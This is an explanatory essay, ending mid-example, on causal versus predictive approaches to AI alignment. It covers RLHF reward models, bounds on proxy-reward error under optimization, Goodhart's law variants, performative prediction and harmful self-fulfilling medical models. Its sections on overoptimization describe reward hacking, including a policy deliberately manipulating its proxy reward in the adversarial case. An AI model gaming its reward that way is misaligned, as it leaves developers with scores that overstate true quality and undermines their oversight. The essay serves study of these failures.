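# Causal and predictive approaches to AI alignment: evaluating a policy when optimization changes the data

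## Background: predicting an outcome and choosing an action

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Because these intentions are hard to write down as a formula, developers often collect human judgments, train one model to predict them, and train a second model to produce whatever the first one scores highly. Using a prediction as a target, or acting on it in any other way, may change the conditions under which it was accurate. Economists and medical statisticians studied this problem well before language models existed.

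Suppose a company wants to improve its language model. It samples pairs of responses from the current model, asks people which response in each pair they prefer, and trains a *reward model* to predict their choices. On fresh pairs from the current model, the reward model usually picks the response that people pick. The company then trains a new language model to score highly on the reward model, and the scores rise. The check on fresh pairs can't show whether the new model is better, because those pairs came from the old model and the new one writes different responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the problem to the growing difference between the reward model's training examples and the responses it has to score as training moves the new model further from the old one.

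A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy that maps prompts to responses. The *logging policy* is the one in use when the data was collected, here the old model. The *target policy* is the new model, which the company wants to evaluate. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Here the developers cause the shift themselves, moving the data towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

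The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the developers care about. The two can differ because the reward model mispredicts what people would choose, and also because people's choices don't fully reflect that quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. In it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and they distinguished these preferences from human values at large.

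### From preferences to a policy

The standard version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from November 2026, describes it as one part of a longer training sequence. Developers also train on example answers, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. RLHF covers the qualities that no program can check. (A program's verdict can be a proxy too, since software can pass its tests and still not work.)

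RLHF begins with a language model, π₀, that already follows instructions. Developers sample several responses to the same prompt x from π₀ and ask a person to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

Next, the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each response a score r and ties its chance of winning to the difference in scores:

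P(people prefer y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A response that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the pairs, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reward models can't reach nearly perfect accuracy because people disagree. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and the reward models matched the labelers they had learned from about 72 percent of the time.

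That average is taken over pairs that π₀ produced, so a response that π₀ almost never gives carries almost no weight in it. The reward model can be badly wrong about such a response without lowering its measured accuracy much.

The last stage is the optimization. A new policy π starts as a copy of π₀. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from π, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from π₀, so the quantity to maximize is

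(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *KL divergence* in the penalty measures how far π has moved from π₀. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two policies are identical. If π dropped responses that made up half of π₀'s probability and doubled the probability of the rest, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. The KL penalty is largest when π gives substantial probability to responses that π₀ almost never gave. The reward model has the least evidence about those responses. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit *overoptimization*, which means optimizing a proxy so far that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall.

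The setting β controls how much freedom the optimizer has. In the ideal solution, each response's probability under π is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, a three-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 20. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by about 400. Errors in r are exponentiated in the same way. The training data come from the old policy, but accuracy matters on the responses that the optimized policy makes likely. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to.

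Developers can also collect new comparisons on the new policy's responses and repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, though most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

### Three questions about an aspirin

Asking whether a new policy is better means asking what would happen if it were adopted, which is a different kind of question from asking which things usually occur together. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) distinguishes three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Taking an aspirin for a headache can illustrate all three.

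Suppose someone with a headache took an aspirin an hour ago. We can predict how likely it is that the headache has gone by looking at past cases where people took an aspirin and calculating the share who recovered. This probability is written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given that we observe x.

Someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take an aspirin wants to know what will happen if they take it. This is a question about an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside. The probability of outcome y when x is set this way is written P(y | do(x)).

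A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened in a recorded case under a different action. For example, if someone took aspirin and their headache went away, we can ask whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

Some invented numbers show how far the answers can diverge. Of 200 people with headaches, 100 have mild ones and 100 have severe ones.

| | Took aspirin | Recovered | Took nothing | Recovered |
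|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Aspirin helps in both groups, but the people who took it recovered less often overall. Learning that someone took aspirin lowers their predicted chance of recovery, because it suggests a severe headache. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes their association differ from the action's effect. If severity is the only confounder, 65 percent would recover if all 200 people were given aspirin, compared with 50 percent if nobody were.

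The counterfactual question is harder still. A trial that assigns aspirin by coin flip to people with severe headaches could confirm recovery rates of 40 percent with aspirin and 20 percent without it, but the results wouldn't determine what share of those who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered anyway. That share is half if aspirin never makes anyone worse, but could be as low as zero if aspirin cures some people and keeps others ill. More generally, Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and that more data from a lower level can't substitute. He supplies the missing information with structural causal models, which are equations for how each variable arises from its direct causes.

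The same distinctions apply to language models. Responses with citations may get higher ratings in a company's logs, but training the model to cite more might have no effect on ratings if citations mostly appear on factual questions that the model already answers well. Neither the logs nor an experiment on other users fully answers the further question of whether a particular annoyed user would have been content with a different answer.

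*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the level of seeing and treats the effects of actions as a typical concern of reinforcement learning. RLHF involves both. The policy acts in that it writes new responses, but the reward for each response is a prediction from a model trained with supervised learning.

### Two ways to frame alignment

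On the predictive framing, alignment means learning an accurate model of outcomes, or of human approval, and acting on it. This is a reasonable position, and for some decisions it is plainly correct. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Write a for the action, Y for the outcome (rain) and u for the payoff. Then

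du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂a)

An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so ∂Y/∂a, the effect of the action on the outcome, is zero. A good forecast is then enough to work out ∂u/∂a, the direct benefit of carrying the umbrella. A rain dance pays off only by causing rain, so its value depends on ∂Y/∂a, which a forecast does not help to estimate. "Prediction Policy Problems" uses hip and knee replacement as its worked example, since the surgery is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. The paper predicts deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, leaving out the first month partly to exclude deaths caused by the operation itself.

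Choosing a response, like deciding whether to do a rain dance, seems to require knowing how the action affects the outcome, because the response itself brings about the approval. The predictive approach can account for this because a reward model takes the response as an input, and a hidden common cause of the response and the approval is unlikely when labelers see only a prompt and some responses. Such a cause is much more likely in logs from a deployed system. Even with careful labeling, a reward model can give credit to a feature such as length only because it tended to accompany good responses. *Everything Is Prediction*, which defends prediction as the basic object of machine learning, concedes that an intervention calls for P(y | do(x)), which accuracy can't supply without assumptions from outside the predictive model.

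On the causal framing, alignment means estimating the effect of adopting a policy, which is the average true reward if π answers the prompts minus the average if π₀ does. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of deciding whom a public service should help. Let Y(0) be what happens to a person without help and Y(1) what happens with it. A "prediction view" ranks people by the expected value of Y(0), their risk if nobody steps in. A "policy intervention view" ranks them by the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), the difference that help would make. In homelessness services the two can pick different people, because those at highest risk aren't always those whom a given kind of housing support helps most. Raji and colleagues consider ranking by risk defensible, because risk is easier to estimate and the ranking reflects a commitment to protecting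 the worst-off. They object that organizations often make the choice by default, when they adopt a tool that somebody else has built.

Researchers have begun to apply the causal framing to alignment and planning. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment (2025)* examines preference learning from a causal perspective. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs (2026)* represents a distribution shift as an intervention on a causal model of the environment, so that a planner can work out how the shift would affect a policy.

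The causal and predictive framings differ little while the policy stays fixed. New responses come from the same source as those in the test set, so a predictor that was right on average remains so. A Stanford GSB article on the economist Susan Athey's work makes a similar point about stable environments, where good performance on test data is enough and how or why the algorithm works hardly matters.

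A change of policy can break this agreement by making the predictions wrong. A small average error on π₀'s responses does not usefully limit the average error on π's responses if π favors responses that π₀ rarely produced. Decisions can also go wrong while the predictions stay accurate. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumor grows. It correctly predicts shorter survival for fast-growing tumors. A clinician concludes from the prediction that the patient won't live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy, and withholds it. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped most. They die sooner, as predicted, so a check of the model's accuracy after deployment finds no problem. *When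 accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that monitoring should look first at how treatment and patient outcomes change.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a randomized trial as the ultimate test of a model. The trial randomly assigns some groups of clinicians to use the model and others to work without it, then compares their patients' outcomes. A company can run a similar test by randomly assigning users to one of two language models. These trials take time and expose people to a policy that may be worse, so there is much interest in *off-policy evaluation*, the attempt to estimate a target policy's performance from records collected under a logging policy.

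### What counts as evidence

Claims about how well these approaches work rest on theory, experiments in which researchers know the true answer, and records of deployed systems. These three kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

A theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions. It can show that a method must fail, or that no amount of a certain kind of data will answer a question. The proof does not establish whether a particular language model and its users meet those assumptions.

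Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so some experiments use a stand-in whose scores are known. Gao and colleagues introduced the most common design in 2023. A large *gold reward model* labels the comparisons in place of human judges, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the researchers optimize a policy against the smaller model. They can then score every policy with both models and see where the scores diverge. Because they control the whole set-up, they can change one part at a time and establish what causes or fixes a failure. But the gold model is still a neural network, and is probably easier for another network to imitate than a population of people is.

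Records of deployed systems involve real users and real consequences, so they can establish that a failure happened outside the laboratory. If a company assigned users to policies at random, the records can also show how much difference one change made in one product. Without random assignment, confounders can distort the comparison. The records rarely show how an undeployed policy would have performed, and companies decide which records to publish.

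## Theory: why a predictor fails once a policy is optimized against it

An imperfect reward model can fail under optimization even if the people it imitates never change their minds, because the optimizer searches for high scores and some of the highest scores are mistakes. A predictor can also fail because people change their behavior in response to the system that uses it, so the pattern it learned no longer holds.

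### How far the proxy can drift from the true reward

Let r(x, y) be the proxy reward for response y to prompt x, as before, and let r*(x, y) be the true reward. The error is e = r − r*. For a given prompt, the average error under the new policy π is

Σ π(y | x) · e(x, y) = Σ π₀(y | x) · w(x, y) · e(x, y), where w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. A response that π gives ten times as often as π₀ did has a weight of 10. The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's responses, which are the ones the developers have. Rewriting the sum this way requires *overlap*, which means that π₀ has a nonzero probability of giving any response that π gives. Without overlap, some of π's responses never appear in the old data, so that data can't be used to bound the error on them.

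The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. Applied here, it gives

|average proxy reward − average true reward|, both under π ≤ √(mean of w² under π₀) × √(mean of e² under π₀)

The last factor is the reward model's ordinary error on old data. The factor before it depends only on how far the policy has moved. If π equals π₀, every weight is 1 and so is the factor. If π drops half of π₀'s probability and doubles the rest, the mean squared weight is 2 and the factor is about 1.4.

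Best-of-n sampling is a convenient test case because it optimizes without any training. The system draws n responses from π₀ and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A response that outscores a share u of π₀'s responses is returned if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. It can appear in any of the n draws, so its weight is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Squaring this weight and averaging over u from 0 to 1 gives a mean squared weight of n²/(2n − 1). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same quantity minus one, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is the chi-squared divergence of the best-of-n policy from π₀.

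| n | Mean squared weight | Factor on the old error | KL divergence from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 32.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 128.3 | 11.3 | 4.5 |

Suppose the reward model's root mean square error on old responses is 0.3 points. The average proxy reward can then overstate the average true reward by up to 0.86 points with 16 candidates and up to 3.4 points with 256. KL divergence is a poor indicator of this increase because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the maximum overstatement grows with the square root.

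The gap reaches its limit only when the error on each response is proportional to that response's weight. For n = 256, such a reward model is almost perfect on 98 percent of the old responses, is wrong by about half a point at the 99th percentile of its scores, and overrates its highest-scoring response by nearly 7 points. It can have the same average error on old data as a reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere.

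No algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare an algorithm's output with that of some better policy whose mean squared weight is at most C. They prove that for any algorithm, some true reward and some reward model with mean squared error ε² on old responses leave the algorithm at least ¼·√(C·ε²) short of the better policy. Apart from the factor of ¼, this is the product in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound.

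Best-of-n does worse than this in some cases, because raising n has two opposing effects. It makes a good response more likely to be among the candidates, and the loss from missing one falls roughly as C/n. But it also makes it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model overrates, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the resulting loss grows as √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The best n lies in between, but it depends on the prompt and on errors that the developer can't see. Their alternative adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, so that the amount of caution can be set separately from the number of candidates. Its guarantee matches the limit above up to a constant, and drawing more candidates doesn't weaken it.

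### Selecting for error

The bound covers the worst arrangement of errors. To see what selection does when errors are benign, suppose they average zero and are unrelated to quality. Let the true quality V and the error X of each response be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the proxy score is V + X.

If we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.55, because the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average about 1.77 of the winning score is true gain and the other 1.77 is error. Choosing by true quality would have gained about 2.51. The chosen response is still much better than a typical one, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

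The same example shows how cautious a worst-case guarantee has to be. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ on the behavior of a base policy, here π₀. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the example ρ is about 0.71. The formula guarantees some improvement for up to 12 candidates and none beyond that. With 100 candidates it allows a loss of about 3.5 standard deviations, although the actual result is a gain of 1.77. The difference comes from what each calculation assumes. A correlation leaves open where the errors lie, and independent normal errors don't pile up on the responses that the optimizer prefers.

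The shape of the error distribution matters as much as the size of the error. A *heavy-tailed* distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality isn't, an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous error and ordinary quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the error X and the quality V are independent, and the tail of X is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of V. Then, as the threshold t rises, the average V among responses scoring above t approaches the average over all responses, so selection gains nothing in the limit. If the tail of X is instead lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V among the selected responses grows without bound.

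Quality can fall as the score rises even before that limit is reached. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error and finds only a weak effect for normal errors. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it finds that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the measure's highest values. An extremely high score then almost certainly reflects error, although a moderately high one may still reflect quality.

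The KL penalty in RLHF may not prevent this. As an invented example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under π₀, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new policy that gives such responses 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like π₀, raises the average error by about 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead gives responses with errors above a million, once in 100,000 responses, produces the same increase at a divergence of 0.0003. This second policy is nearly identical to π₀, including in true quality, yet its average proxy reward is 15 points higher. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, any policy that raised its average by 15 would need a KL divergence of at least 150. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and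 a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The mean squared weight would detect what the KL divergence misses. It is about 100,000 and 100 million for the two invented policies. This is one argument for the chi-squared penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend. They also object to the usual penalty for policies that act over many steps. In a simulated insulin controller, a policy that is only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step can produce glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Its choices in each situation resemble the base policy's, but it reaches very different situations. Their proposed penalty therefore compares the situations that the new and base policies reach and the actions they take there. This comparison is the same as the usual one for a chatbot that gives a single response, but differs for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

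Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy-tailed error in practice. They scored 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens the evidence was less clear. They also searched directly for strings that the reward model overrates. A policy that output the best of these 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original and a reward less than 0.03 higher, a very small gain for such a large divergence. So these models, which are small by current standards, appear to be light-tailed. However, the theorems that offer reassurance about light-tailed error also require the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems false in practice.

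*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a reward model with low test error leads to a good policy. It measures failure by *regret*, the amount by which the resulting policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. If the data distribution is fixed and covers everything, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But however small the error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to achieve it and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when the training penalizes departures from the old policy.

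Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one response in 100,000 from π₀ is a certain kind of nonsense. The reward model gives this nonsense a score of 1, although its true reward is 0. It scores everything else correctly, and the best sensible answers get 0.9. Its average error on responses from π₀ is 0.00001. A test on 10,000 random responses from π₀ would contain no nonsense about nine times in ten. An unrestrained optimizer would produce only the nonsense, because it gets the highest score.

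Neither the example nor the theorem shows how often optimization does harm, which depends on where real reward models make mistakes and whether real optimizers find them.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general idea is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

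Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a predictor can fail once a policy is optimized against it. They acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed, but the categories are useful because the remedies differ.

The best-of-100 example shows *regressional* failure. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy also chooses high noise. Every inexact proxy has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this kind of failure as seemingly the easiest to overcome, by using Bayes' rule. In the example, Bayes' rule halves every score, and the halved scores predict quality correctly on average, even for the highest-scoring response. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The correction improves the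 choice of response only if some scores are noisier than others and it shrinks those more. With heavy-tailed error, the proxy is still the goal plus noise, but the change in the noise distribution is enough to turn a disappointing gain into no gain.

*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization leads to situations unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator. Under ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy. A policy that controlled a few autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which raised the average by speeding up highway traffic but left the cars on the ramps stuck. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the original data contained no sign of this problem. The overrated nonsense in the previous example is also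 an extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behavior can change sharply as a system scales up.

In *causal* failure, acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal as the correlation between them suggested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives the example of a reward model that credits length because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing against it can produce longer answers that are no better. Causal failure can also occur when a model is entirely correct until someone acts on it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one place that they slow the wind.

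*Adversarial* failure involves other agents with their own goals. The standard example, which may not be historical, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In AI, the adversary might be the policy itself, deliberately manipulating the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

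The Cauchy-Schwarz bound applies to regressional failure, extremal failure and the answer-length case, because it does not depend on why a response has the error it has. But it assumes that the error on a given response is the same before and after deployment. That assumption fails in the windmill and cobra examples. When the world changes in response to the policy, e changes too, and a predictor can be wrong about situations that it used to get right.

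### When people react to the predictor

Economists ran into this problem when they used equations estimated from the past behavior of households and firms to forecast the effects of new government policies. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that this behavior had depended on what people expected the government to do. When people learn of a new policy, they revise their expectations and decide differently. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

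One of Lucas's examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. An unexpected rise in prices can increase output for a while, because each supplier mistakes it for stronger demand for its own product. A government that sees this pattern in past data might try to raise output further with steadily higher inflation. Once suppliers expect the inflation, they stop making this mistake, and the extra output disappears.

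*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) stresses that this can happen without anyone gaming the prediction, a difference from Goodhart's law as people commonly understand it. For example, when a navigation app recommends the fastest road and thousands of drivers take it, the road becomes slow even though the drivers only wanted to get home.

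The formal set-up replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary machine learning with a *distribution map*. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Perdomo and colleagues note that this is an interventional distribution, the one that follows from setting the model to θ. The quantity that matters after deployment is the *performative risk*, the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

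PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and varies only the θ inside the loss. When a deployed model becomes inaccurate, people usually retrain it on the data that has come in since. Each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced.

Suppose a police force forecasts the number of drug offenses in a district each week and sends patrols in proportion to the forecast. More patrols lead to more recorded offenses. If the forecast is θ, the police record an average of 10 + 0.5θ offenses. Without a forecast, the average is 10, so the first model predicts 10. The average then rises to 15. The next model predicts 15, and the average rises to 17.5. Later forecasts rise through 18.75 and 19.4 towards 20. A forecast of 20 would not change, because it produces an average of exactly 20.

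The final model is accurate, and further retraining would leave it unchanged. But its forecast is twice the level that would have been recorded without a forecast, even though drug use in the district may never have changed. An auditor who compared forecasts with records would have seen the errors shrink every week.

A model that is the best one for the data it produces is *performatively stable*. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining leads to such a point. Their condition has three ingredients. The sensitivity ε is the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and the smoothness β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or with θ. Retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

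ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the police example ε is 0.5, and the distance to 20 halves every week. If each extra forecast offense led to 1.2 extra recorded ones, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. If each led to one fewer recorded offense, the forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where retraining never settles once one of their assumptions fails, so none of the assumptions can simply be dropped. Some systems that violate the condition will still settle.

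The model with the lowest performative risk is called *performatively optimal*, and a stable model may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts an 83 percent chance, but heads comes up 77 percent of the time. Although the optimal model is miscalibrated, it has a lower average squared error because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

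This is troubling when the model predicts a person rather than a coin. Minimizing performative risk can reward a model for making people easier to predict, and neither the stable nor the optimal solution depends on whether the outcome is good for them. The two solutions are close when the loss has strong curvature and the data respond weakly to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can check whether a model is stable by retraining that model alone, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would have changed the data.

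### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model whose predictions can change the outcome. When a model predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction looks correct because it contributed to the death. When a model predicts a high risk of readmission, the hospital provides follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so a prediction that helped the patient looks wrong.

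*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) characterizes a set of models that harm a group of patients while continuing to predict well. In its lung cancer example, doctors withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, 100 have fast-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy. After six months, 70 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive. A model learns these rates. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 percent, and without treatment only 20 of the fast group survive.

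A common measure of a medical model is its *discrimination*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's discrimination rises from 0.65 before the new rule to 0.75 after it, even though twenty more people die.

Comparing predicted with observed survival rates, a check of the model's *calibration*, would expose this particular failure, since the model predicted 40 percent survival in the fast group and only 20 percent survived. But calibration is an odd requirement for deployment. If the predictions match the survival rate in each group both before and after the hospital adopts the model, then adopting it did not change survival in any group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model well calibrated at both times is useless for making decisions. A useful model should make its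 own predictions wrong, but a harmful one may do so too, so accuracy after deployment doesn't show whether patients benefited. Determining that requires comparing their outcomes with what would have happened under the old treatment rule.

### Learning from a population that the model is changing

An organization that suspects its model will change people's behavior might test it on a small group before releasing it more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove upper limits on the difference between a model's error on the sample and its error on the whole population when either or both react to its predictions. The limits grow with the share of people in the sample who react, so a trial gives a weaker guarantee about the population when the model changes the behavior of more participants. In the worst case, the people in the trial behave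 as the model predicted and the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a routing app while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area avoid the routes it recommends.

If nobody knows how people will react to a model, the version fitted before any reaction has the tightest guarantee. The common practice of retraining on data altered by those reactions loosens the guarantee with each round. The later rounds are still worth observing because they help estimate how many people will react when the model is released to everyone.

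Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of these limits with German employment records. Job centers can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which then changes who stays unemployed. Among 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, the researchers counted 1,816 (3 percent) whose records changed within 14 days, and treated these changes as reactions to a model's predictions. With 95 percent probability, the refitted model's log loss on the original population would exceed its log loss on the altered sample by no more than 0.3. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that limit and the reactions for 0.29. The limit is loose, since predicting 50 percent for everybody gives a log loss of 0.69.

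Most populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data at time t as a mixture in which a share 1 − αₜ responds to the model and a share αₜ follows some outside process. The outside share weakens the feedback, so the condition for retraining to keep up becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share at any time. In the police example with 1.2 extra records per forecast offense, the forecasts grew without limit. If half of the records came from a source that stays at 10 regardless of patrols, the combined average would be 10 + 0.6θ, and retraining would settle at 25.

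Dilution helps only if the outside process moves slowly. The stable point now shifts over time, and Lee and Zrnic prove a bound on the cumulative excess loss from retraining that grows with the total distance the stable point moves. Applying the theorem to a real system would require knowing how strongly people respond to the model and how quickly everything else is changing. Organizations seldom have the records needed to estimate either. Rodemann and colleagues had to present their job-center calculation as an illustration, because applying the bounds properly would have required the predictions that caseworkers actually saw.

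## Theory: what a causal model adds

Developers can correct a reward model that overrates a rare kind of response by labeling more responses of that kind. But more data from the old policy cannot correct a predictor that is already exactly right about that data and still wrong about what will happen when someone acts on its predictions.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with results from Charig and colleagues (1986). Doctors had treated 350 kidney-stone patients with open surgery and another 350 with a less invasive procedure.

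| | Surgery succeeded | Less invasive treatment succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A model that predicts success from the treatment alone would predict a 78 percent success rate for surgery and 83 percent for the alternative. Both predictions are right for new patients as long as doctors keep choosing treatments the same way. But surgery did better for both small and large stones. It did worse overall because, as in the aspirin example, doctors had used it mostly for the harder cases, here the large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

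We can estimate how well a treatment would work if everybody received it by applying its success rates for small and large stones to all 700 patients, of whom 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones.

Surgery: (357/700) × 93.1% + (343/700) × 73.0% = 83.3%

Less invasive treatment: (357/700) × 86.7% + (343/700) × 68.8% = 77.9%

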